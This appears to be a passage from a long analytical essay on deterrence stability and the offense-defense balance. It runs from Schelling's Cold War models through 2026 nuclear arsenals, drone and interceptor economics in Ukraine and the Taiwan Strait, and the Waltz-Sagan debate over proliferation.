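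In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) works out how the size of both arsenals affects this calculation. He assumes that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker then needs just over 200 missiles against an arsenal of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A rival with matching forces could therefore threaten a small arsenal by cheating slightly on a treaty, but would have to triple its forces to threaten a large one. This shows that deep cuts can make a balance less stable, though Schelling did not present it as a general case for arms races.

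### The fear of surprise

Schelling's best-known illustration is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other between two rational players. In one example, each side values peace at 1, a surprise attack of its own at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and being attacked by surprise at −0.5. He assumes each side has some known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If both intend to hold back, each can expect a payoff of (1 − P)². A side that decides to attack instead can expect 0.5 × (1 − P). Holding back is therefore better only if P is below 50 percent.

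He had expected each side's fear to raise the chance of war step by step, but in this model fear has no effect until P reaches the threshold, when both sides attack. The threshold depends on how much surprise is worth. If a surprise attack is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the threshold falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. A balance could therefore look stable for years while weapons became more vulnerable, then fail over a suspicion that both governments would have ignored earlier.

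Warning systems can make the problem worse. A more sensitive system is more likely to detect a real attack but also more likely to raise a false alarm, and if one side acts on a false alarm, the other suffers. In another model, Schelling shows that each side, considering only its own safety, will make its system more sensitive than is best for both. The two sides would find it hard to agree on less sensitive systems because neither can observe how long the other would wait before firing.

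He proposed protecting the weapons. He compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West, in which either man can kill the other and the faster one survives. If both men could be sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would need to draw first. By the same logic, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of survival.

### Exposed bombers, the missile gap and Cuba

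The American bomber force of the 1950s fell well short of this standard. Wohlstetter calculated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that missed or failed, the attacker had an advantage of at least ten to one. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds once put an extremely large part of the bomber force out of action. Bombers on the ground remain vulnerable. In June 2025, Ukraine hit Russian strategic bombers at their bases with small drones.

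Wohlstetter was right that the bombers were exposed but overestimated how soon the Soviet Union could exploit this. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. That August, an American reconnaissance satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

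Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production backfired by strengthening political support in Washington for a rapid buildup, and the United States eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Satellite images corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles without Moscow's cooperation, but they also exposed Soviet weakness. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

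A year later Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. One of his motives was to defend Cuba, and historians usually count the American lead as another. An American U-2 aircraft photographed the sites on October 14, 1962, before most of the missiles were ready. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and his advisers debated an air strike to destroy the missiles before they became operational. Khrushchev removed them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that Jupiters, based close to the Soviet Union and slow to fuel, would be easy targets.

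American leaders did not know during the crisis that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, or that a Soviet submarine that American destroyers were forcing to the surface carried a nuclear torpedo. Because these weapons were secret, they could not deter the Americans, but they could have turned an invasion or a clash at sea into a nuclear war. The crisis still gives the optimists some support, since it ended peacefully and Kennedy did not try to disarm the Soviet Union, even though the United States had a large nuclear advantage and the Soviet intercontinental force was small and exposed.

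In the 1970s, both superpowers began to deploy missiles that carried several independently aimed warheads, which revived the problem of vulnerability. In the example above, an attacker with one warhead per missile would fire 2,000 missiles to destroy about 960 of the other side's 1,000, using up more of its own force than it destroyed. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200 missiles. A missile with ten warheads is also a better target, since two incoming warheads can destroy all ten. According to Jervis, many analysts therefore opposed independently aimed warheads but favored multiple warheads without independent aim, which help a retaliating missile get through city defenses but are less useful against silos.

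False alarms were more dangerous when a government's forces might not survive an attack, because a government with a secure force can wait for proof. In November 1979 a training program, run by mistake on the computers of the North American air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered reflected sunlight as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction without proof. Even bombers that are vulnerable on the ground allow some delay, because commanders can send them up and call them back, but Wohlstetter noted that nobody could reliably recall a missile. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American.

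### Submarines and the two kinds of concealment

From 1960 the United States also kept nuclear missiles on submarines, and the Soviet Union developed a similar force. Schelling argued that Americans should find these submarines reassuring on both sides, because an enemy that cannot lose its missiles in a surprise attack has no need to fire early. He thought Americans should perhaps not even wish to be the only ones with an invulnerable submarine. The US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines in case the Soviet Union found a way first, but he suggested that the country should hope the search would fail.

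Jervis considers submarine missiles almost purely defensive, partly because they were too inaccurate in 1978 to destroy many military targets. That reason no longer holds after the improvement from 9 to 90 percent, but his more important one does. The main threat to a missile submarine comes from the sensors, ships and attack submarines that hunt it, and its own missiles are little use for hunting other submarines. A state that wants only to deter could in principle do without hunting forces, but in practice it would want to know how a rival might find its own submarines, and it needs similar equipment to protect its shipping.

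Concealment was stabilizing at sea, although it had contributed to the missile gap and the Cuban crisis. The location of a missile submarine is secret, but its existence doesn't need to be. Satellites can photograph submarines under construction and in port, so a rival can know roughly how many missiles it faces without being able to destroy them. Soviet secrecy in the late 1950s and in Cuba concealed the number of missiles, or their presence, which left the United States to guess whether it was falling behind.

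This distinction also limits what inspectors can do. Schelling observed that if an enemy can hit anything it can locate and destroy anything it can hit, only concealment can protect a retaliatory force. Continuous inspection would reassure each side about the other's plans but also give it a list of targets.

Lieber and Press argue that nuclear weapons are becoming harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, long-endurance drones and ground sensors, and can pass their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press add that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during the Cold War. They conclude that further nuclear cuts could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy while the sensors and conventional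 weapons that threaten them keep improving.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for this judgment about America's own missile submarines. This is a strong objection to any claim that all retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable. American forces could follow Soviet submarines, but that does not show that anyone can follow American ones. Weaker states may still be losing their protection, however, and Lieber and Press themselves expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen. Press notes that even experts who think AI could help deceive sensors as well as improve them expect commanders to become less confident that their forces would survive.

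### The balance in 2026

China is the clearest case of a state trying to make its retaliation more certain. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its stockpile grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to 620 a year later, and that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Chinese missile submarines patrol almost continuously and may carry nuclear warheads, and China is developing an early-warning system. China may already have deployed up to 34 warheads, which Kristensen and Korda think are probably meant to strengthen its second-strike capability.

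China's silo buildup could be stabilizing if it makes Beijing less afraid of losing its whole arsenal in a first strike. But silo missiles can be used to strike first or to retaliate, as they could in the Cold War, and American planners can't assume that China will only retaliate. Satellites can photograph the new silos, but they can't easily show which ones contain missiles or whether those missiles carry nuclear warheads.

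The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about a sixth of the peak. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose to about 9,745. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 2025 was the ninth straight year of increase.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits while the two countries negotiated a successor. Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue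 on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations have begun, and they would probably be slow if they did. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" because the subject requires very lengthy work by experts, as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

The end of the treaty removes information as well as limits. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on official declarations made under it, and now have to estimate American and Russian deployments from other public evidence. Satellites still make another missile gap on the scale of the 1950s unlikely, because new silos and submarines are hard to hide. Warheads added to existing missiles are much harder to see. Kimball wants the five oldest nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads in this way,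 but without inspections, outsiders would have trouble checking that promise.

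## Whether cheap weapons favor the attacker

A cheap weapon favors the attacker only if the defender has no cheaper counter to it. Nuclear deterrence was stable partly because missiles cost less to protect than to destroy. The literature on molecular manufacturing seldom compared the price of a weapon with the price of its counter.

### The price of the counter

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, compare two definitions of the offense-defense balance as a cost ratio. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's at which the attacker wins. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a rival that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker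 would need to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has already deployed.

Jervis's k, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar of attack, can depend heavily on which weapon the defender uses. Public estimates for the Shahed, a propeller-driven long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia also builds, mostly fall between $20,000 and $50,000. A PAC-3 interceptor for the American Patriot air defense system costs $3.7 million, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *A cost too high to protect the sky* (2026). If a defender fires two of them at a $35,000 drone, k is over 200. Ukraine now also uses small interceptor drones, which reportedly cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and half of them hit, destroying a Shahed costs about $6,000, and k is less than 0.2.

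These figures leave out the radars, crews and launch sites that cheap interceptors need near every target, as well as the value of the target itself. On March 27, 2026, an Iranian strike on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $270 million, about as much as 70 PAC-3 missiles. A defender can therefore have good reason to fire a multimillion-dollar missile at a cheap drone, though it will eventually run out of missiles. The Global Taiwan Institute reports that the war put pressure on the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to seek Ukrainian interceptor drones instead of Patriots.

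### When both sides buy more

Lynn-Jones's definition implicitly assumes that the ratio of spending an attacker needs to overcome a defender is the same at every level of investment. If $3 million of offense is just enough to overcome $1 million of defense, then $6 million must be just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They begin with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might be measured by the territory captured, the number of missiles that hit, or simply whether the attacker wins.

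From this function they derive the "ratio-for-success", which is the size of a defense divided by the size of the smallest attack that would achieve a chosen level of success against it. A ratio of 2 means each dollar of attack overcomes two dollars of defense, so a higher ratio is better for the attacker. This is essentially Jervis's k, except that it can change as the two sides' forces grow.

Their model of a ground invasion has a border with ten points where an attacker might break through. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but can use no more than one unit of force at each, because tightly packed troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so each unit of defenders cancels out two units of attackers.

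If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at every point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets a total of 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, enough to stop the most the attacker can send there. When each side has x units, where x is a whole number up to five, x × (1 − 2x/10) units get through.

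| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Total that breaks through | Smallest attack that gets one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | None is large enough | 0 |

In the last two columns, the defender's force stays the same while the attacker's varies. The attacker needs five units to get one past four defending units, but no attack of any size succeeds against five defending units.

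Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When forces are small, growth on both sides mainly helps the attacker exploit thinly defended points. As forces grow further, the defender can fill the border and those points disappear. The model is very simple, but the pattern held when they added reinforcements and more realistic losses. They also find it in a model of the search for software vulnerabilities. They cite the Maginot Line as a historical example. France did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a war in which both sides had twice the resources might have gone better for the defender.

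The pattern holds only if the defender can protect every point well enough to win there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible against missiles. If an attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, each with probability P of destroying its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is A × (1 − P)^(D/A), and some fraction of those will hit. If P is 80 percent and each side fires 10, two get through. If each side fires 1,000, 200 get through. To keep the number at about two, the defender would need nearly 4,000 interceptors, or almost four per missile instead of one. Enough interceptors might stop every missile, but the interceptors would probably interfere with or destroy one another first.

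Drones might be able to form such a wall. They can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several incoming drones in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think growing swarms may help attackers first and defenders later, though they call this "plausible but far from certain". The effect also matters less if guns turn out to be the main defense. In a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they add that the effects of larger numbers are easier to predict than those of a new kind of weapon. Drones have recently changed in both number and kind, so it is hard to find a clean test of their theory.

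### Large drones against modern air defenses

Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, many analysts assumed that drones favored the attacker because they are small, slow and able to fly low, which supposedly makes them hard to detect. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption against the engineering literature on radar and air defense. They considered only armed drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff, such as the American Reaper.

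Small size, low speed and low altitude did not help drones evade radar as much as people thought. Small size has a limited effect because a radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects, so a drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much as another is still detectable at half the distance. Radars tend to filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filters. Flying low keeps a drone below the horizon for longer, but defenders can put their radars on masts, hills or aircraft. A radar 10 meters above flat ground can detect a drone flying at 100 meters from about 55 kilometers away, while a radar on a 400-meter hill can detect it from more than 120 kilometers.

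Calcara and colleagues conclude that these drones would not regularly get through the defenses of a country with modern, integrated radars and missiles. They object to forecasts that assume drones will improve while air defenses stay the same, though they do not predict how the next generation of drones will perform.

But the study does not settle the question for cheap weapons. It excludes small drones on the grounds that their range and payload are too limited to matter beyond the tactical level, and a Shahed weighs only about 200 kilograms. It also mainly examines whether a defender can find and hit a drone, while the difficulty with cheap drones is often the cost of hitting them all.

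### The front line in Ukraine

Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, predicted early on that small drones used near the front would favor the defender. He argued that an attacking force has to move, which makes it visible, while defenders can watch from prepared positions without giving themselves away. Cheap sensors and long-range weapons make movement even more dangerous. He expected defenders to be able to launch hundreds or even thousands of small attack drones at each brigade-sized attack.

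The front in Ukraine has behaved much as he predicted. Russia captured roughly 5,000 square kilometers in 2025, less than one percent of the country, and its advance then stalled. Russian forces took about 140 square kilometers in October 2026 but lost about 167, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited in *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль* (Pervak). *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) puts their net gain in November at just under 20 square kilometers. Ukraine therefore made a net gain of about seven square kilometers over the two months.

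*The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) records a net Russian loss of ground in each of the six reporting periods to the end of November, while the Institute for the Study of War found a small Russian gain in November. By either count, the front barely moved. Ukraine's General Staff estimates that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, which would be about 3,400 for each square kilometer of net gain. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate Russian losses, but even half that number would be very high for so little ground.

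Drones are probably not the only reason the front moves slowly. It had already slowed by the end of 2022, when minefields, trenches and artillery did much of what drones do now, and Russia has also had trouble recruiting soldiers. Drones also help the attacker. Russian units use them to find and hit Ukrainian positions before an assault. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) puts the number of short-range Russian drones neutralized that month at more than 43,000, or about 1,400 a day. The evidence suggests only that when both armies have plenty of cheap drones, taking and holding ground is at least as hard as it was before.

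In a well-known case on the other side, Azerbaijan used drones in 2020 to help recapture territory from Armenian forces. Hammes attributes this to Azerbaijan having adopted modern weapons and methods while its opponent had not.

### Targets far behind the front

Taking territory requires soldiers, but a state can damage power stations even if only some of its drones get through, and it can choose among hundreds of targets. In the drone campaign against Ukraine's rear areas, the advantage passed from one side to the other during 2026.

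*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks how many long-range Russian drones were launched and intercepted each week. Russia was expanding its drone factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, while Ukraine was producing more of the interceptor drones it had tested in combat in 2025. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March. In one week of May, Russia launched 2,500 drones, but Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, and Russian activity then declined noticeably.

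Russia responded with a jet-powered Shahed, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to stop a smaller share of incoming drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. New interceptors existed, but Ukraine still had to refine and mass-produce them.

By late November the defenders had partly caught up. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports more than 1,960 drones that week, including 1,126 jet-powered ones, of which Ukraine shot down 871. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) calculates how many of each kind got through. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions of ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September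 to late November, which implies that Russia fired about 325.

| Russian weapon | Period in 2026 | Share stopped | Number not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven Shaheds, similar drones and decoys | November 22–28 | 91% | About 70 |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | November 22–28 | 77% | 255 |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to late November | 8% | About 300 |

These are Ukrainian military figures, and a drone that escapes interception may still miss its target. Even so, they count against the idea that cheap weapons defeat defenses, because Ukraine is best at stopping the cheapest weapons and worst at stopping the most expensive. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) likewise reports that interceptor drones and mobile gun crews catch most slow drones, while the defense ministry says it needs better means against ballistic missiles. Those missiles get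 through because they are fast, and that speed is expensive.

Interception also raises the attacker's cost per successful strike. If a $35,000 drone has a 9 percent chance of getting through, the attacker pays an average of nearly $390,000 for each one that does. A jet-powered Shahed gets through about two and a half times as often as the slower drones, so assuming similar damage, it is the better purchase only if it costs less than about two and a half times as much.

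The attacker can still succeed by sending more drones. A power company cares about the number of drones that arrive, and if both sides double their forces while the interception rate stays at 83 percent, that number doubles too. The same problem arises in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model. In early December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were now stopping 80 percent of the jet-powered drones but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Cheap drones can also use up attention and ammunition that defenders need to stop better weapons.

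Russia's success with jets in the summer does not prove that the offense-defense balance has shifted. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, points out that people often confuse this balance with the balance of power. A state that learns to use a new technology before its rivals becomes stronger, but the technology favors offense only if it still makes attacking easier relative to defending after everyone has adapted. By this standard, the interceptors' success in the spring and the jets' success in the summer were temporary leads that each lasted a few months. The long-run balance may lie somewhere between them, if the technology ever stabilizes long enough for one to emerge.

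The speed of these changes may matter as much to arms-race stability as their direction. A state's k could rise from comfortably low in May to uncomfortably high in July. The state would then have to respond within weeks, without knowing whether its rival's advantage will last.

### The Taiwan Strait

Taiwan's defenses raise both questions, because China could try to invade the island or bombard it. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* (2026), Cogan and Panda assessed Taiwan's drone strategy with four indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, how well each side uses its forces compared with the best it could do, and how it employs them in combat. They argue that drones can strengthen the defender by increasing an invader's losses, complicating its supply lines and making the outcome harder to predict before a war starts. But this depends on whether Taiwan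 can buy drones affordably, keep producing them under pressure, adapt its military doctrine and overcome Chinese countermeasures. They describe the balance as dynamic, with China rapidly expanding its own drone forces.

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) also favor using layers of cheap drones against an invasion, but their plan relies on air defenses. A Small Wars Journal article (2026) emphasizes this weak point, arguing that China could launch thousands of cheap drones for the price of one PAC-3 and exhaust Taiwan's stock of interceptors. At $3,000 each, the number would be closer to 1,200, which still supports the argument. The article also cites an estimate that Chinese factories could produce almost a billion armed drones a year. That would be more than 30 every second, and it is hard to see how China could supply them all with explosives, let alone launch them.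 Taiwan's own Sky Bow interceptor is cheaper than the PAC-3, but its $600,000 price would still buy about 200 of the $3,000 drones.

These assessments are easier to reconcile if invasion and bombardment are considered separately. An invasion fleet must cross open water, where ships are visible and exposed to cheap drones, so drones plausibly help Taiwan hold its territory. In a bombardment, China benefits from its larger industry and can choose its targets. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects no fundamental change in the military balance because both sides can use drones, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). But the effects need not cancel out if one side must cross a sea to win.

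Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, gives more general reasons to expect cheap autonomous weapons to help with holding ground. A weapon that waits for an enemy does not need to travel far, so it can be simpler and cheaper than one that has to travel to find a target. It can also operate in a place its owners know, while an attacker's machines may meet weather, terrain or deception that nobody prepared them for. He thinks the overall effect will depend on which uses prove most important.

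### Objections to the theory

Many scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance explains much about war. Lynn-Jones (2001), who is sympathetic to the theory, summarizes the dispute in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* Critics say that the balance is badly defined and impossible to measure, that other factors matter more, and that the theory fails historical tests.

One reason the balance between offense and defense is hard to measure is that scholars disagree about what to include. Van Evera (1998) counted diplomacy as well as technology and geography, so an alliance that comes to a victim's aid shifts the balance towards defense. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it. He prefers to judge the balance by how wars are fought. If evenly matched opponents fight long wars of attrition, defense is stronger, and if they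 fight short wars with decisive battles, offense is stronger. The war in Ukraine, now approaching its fifth anniversary, clearly belongs to the first type. But this method works only after fighting has started, so it can't help a government decide what to build beforehand.

Glaser and Kaufmann maintain that the balance between offense and defense can be measured in advance. Lynn-Jones instead recommends giving up the search for a single balance, because he thinks there are several, for different regions, pairs of states and kinds of conflict. The drone evidence supports him, because one number for Ukraine would have to average a front that hardly moves with power stations that are hit every week. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, even a single border can favor the attacker at one level of forces and the defender at another.

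A second objection is that skill matters more than technology. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, emphasizes how well armies use cover, spread out and combine different kinds of forces. With the same equipment, an attacker can succeed against modern firepower or suffer terrible losses, depending on how well it does this. Keir Lieber argues that changes in technology are a poor explanation for when states go to war. Lynn-Jones lists both men among those who tested the theory and found that it failed.

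Defenders of the theory can answer that the offense-defense balance should describe what happens when both sides use their weapons well, so one army's incompetence doesn't change it. Fearon's example is Germany's early victories in the Second World War. People say tanks gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, yet they also say the tank-heavy front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s favored defense. If the other armies of the 1930s had used tanks as well as Germany did, defense might have had the advantage then too.

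This answer preserves the definition but makes it somewhat less useful in practice. Governments fight armies as they are, and Azerbaijan could attack an opponent that had not yet learned how to deal with drones. When a weapon changes every few months, the two sides may rarely be equally good at using it. For AI-enabled weapons, then, differences in how quickly armies adapt could matter more than any general advantage the technology gives to attackers or defenders.

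Scholars also dispute how well the theory predicts war. Van Evera found that wars since 1815 were more common when conquest was easy, or when leaders thought it was. Fearon replies that this result depends on counting diplomacy as part of the balance. His own review of European wars since 1648 found almost the opposite. Between 1648 and 1789, wars were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defense was strong. Between 1815 and 1914, they were rarer and less costly, but usually short and decisive. He accepts that two facts support the theory: neighbors fight more often than distant states, and the major powers have kept the peace since acquiring nuclear weapons, which he considers defensive when well protected.

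Fearon argues that a strong offense makes war riskier for the people who start it. Suppose a ruler has an even chance of victory. If defense is strong, he will gain or lose a province, but if offense is strong, he will either take the whole enemy country or be deposed. A ruler who cares more about staying in power than about doubling his territory might accept the first gamble and refuse the second. After Napoleon's mass armies showed that a war could destroy a regime, even governments that wanted more territory had a reason to avoid war.

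This is a serious objection to the assumption that weapons favoring attack must lead to war, though the historical support is thin. The century after 1815 differed from the one before in many ways besides military technology, and Fearon concedes that other causes may matter more. The fear of losing everything also failed to restrain the governments of 1914, which believed that offense had the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a middle position with a more recent model, in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defense is very strong, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. As attacking becomes easier, their welfare falls to a low point and then recovers only partly, because war is likely when offense is very strong.

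Cheap drones do not fit easily into Fearon's argument, because they can hurt a country without conquering it. A government that launches a thousand Shaheds at its neighbor's power stations risks similar strikes in return, but not conquest. Kallenborn notes that autonomous weapons also put fewer soldiers in danger, which may make wars seem easier to start. If drones make territory harder to take and distant targets easier to damage, a ruler can keep fighting for years with little chance of winning and little fear of being overthrown by the enemy. Jervis would expect the strong defense to discourage aggression, while Fearon's account of the wars before 1789 suggests that it could make war safer for the rulers who order it.

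## Low entry costs and the number of armed rivals

A weapon's absolute cost determines how many governments can compete, even if its cost relative to its counter, which helps decide who wins, stays the same. Suppose a useful force costs $5 billion and a defender must spend 50 cents to offset each dollar of attack. If the weapon and its counter both become 99 percent cheaper, the ratio k stays at 0.5 and defense is as strong as before, but any government with $50 million can now enter. Treder and others based their prediction of many more armed states on low absolute cost.

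Small states can afford the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone, but it may be a poor purchase against a rival with modern air defenses. Croatia agreed in 2024 to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The Maldives, with about half a million people, reportedly bought three. Ukraine used its TB2s heavily in the first months of Russia's invasion, but observers have hardly seen them since August 2022, and some think Russia shot them all down.

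Later entrants can also avoid the cost of inventing a weapon. Foresight Institute's *Security implications of nanotechnology* quotes the columnist Gregor Wolbring, who expected nanotechnology weapons to spread beyond their inventors because copying them would be easier than making a nuclear weapon. States can buy drones without even having to copy them. Azerbaijan ordered TB2 drones in June 2020 and used them in combat that autumn, possibly with Turkish contractors operating them.

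### Possessors, pairs and rivals

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs and 40 would form 780, so just over four times as many states form nearly 22 times as many pairs. Drone Wars UK lists 54 states with large, reusable armed drones, which form 1,431 pairs. Its list includes Jordan, which may have withdrawn its drones from service, and excludes states that have only one-way attack drones. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, presumably using a broader definition.

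Most of these pairs, such as Togo and the Maldives, which both own TB2s, have nothing to fight about and could not reach each other anyway. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the number of armed conflicts between states rose from three to six in 2025. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so roughly one pair in 3,000 was at war, although almost all of these states have armies.

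The number of rivalries probably grows more slowly than the number of pairs of armed states. If each state has two serious rivals, 9 states have 9 rivalries and 40 states have 40, even though 40 states form 780 pairs. Later entrants may also have fewer enemies than the states that wanted the weapon most. The total number of pairs matters more for dangers that don't require a quarrel, such as an accidental strike or a mistaken accusation.

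Rivalries can also intensify one another. When India arms against China, Pakistan has to consider what the same weapons could do to it. A state with two rivals that might combine needs enough forces to survive an attack by both. If it builds them, each rival alone faces a larger arsenal. More armed states can therefore make arms races worse even if very few pairs of rivals fight.

### Would more nuclear states be safer?

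In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that war could become less likely as more states acquire nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments start conventional wars because they expect even defeat to be bearable, and the damage an enemy threatens is "distant, limited, and problematic". A government facing nuclear war, he argued, has to wonder whether its country will survive, so even a usually reckless one becomes cautious.

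Waltz thought a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, because an attacker would have to know how many warheads there were and where, and destroy them all before their owner could move or fire any. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals suspect that it had more. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

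Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter in his book with Waltz, revised from a 1994 article. He accepts that deterrence can be stable if nobody attacks while a rival is still building its first weapons, both arsenals can survive a first strike, and neither side uses its weapons by accident or without authorization. But he doubts that military organizations will meet these conditions just because it is in their country's interest. They follow routines, protect their own interests and often prefer decisive offensive operations. Officers also tend to leave the aftermath of a war to politicians, which makes the consequences of a preventive attack look less serious than they are. Sagan tests this theory on the United States, where civilian control is strong, and argues that any problems there are likely to be worse in states with weak civilian governments or military rulers.

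Neither man was writing about cheap drones, and their premises fit these weapons unevenly.

| Premise | Nuclear weapons | Cheap drones |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost an attacker more than it could gain | Usually true | Usually false |
| Some of a small force would survive a first strike | Disputed | Plausible, because owners can scatter and hide drones |
| Older weapons remain useful | Mostly true, because missiles do not have to fight other missiles | Often false, because new drones and interceptors appear within months |
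| The weapons spread slowly | True: nine states have them after eight decades | False: Turkey alone has given 24 states their first armed drones since 2021 |
| Only a well-organized state can acquire them | Mostly true | False: Sudan and Libya have them despite years of civil conflict |
| Military organizations make dangerous mistakes | True | True, but each mistake does less damage |

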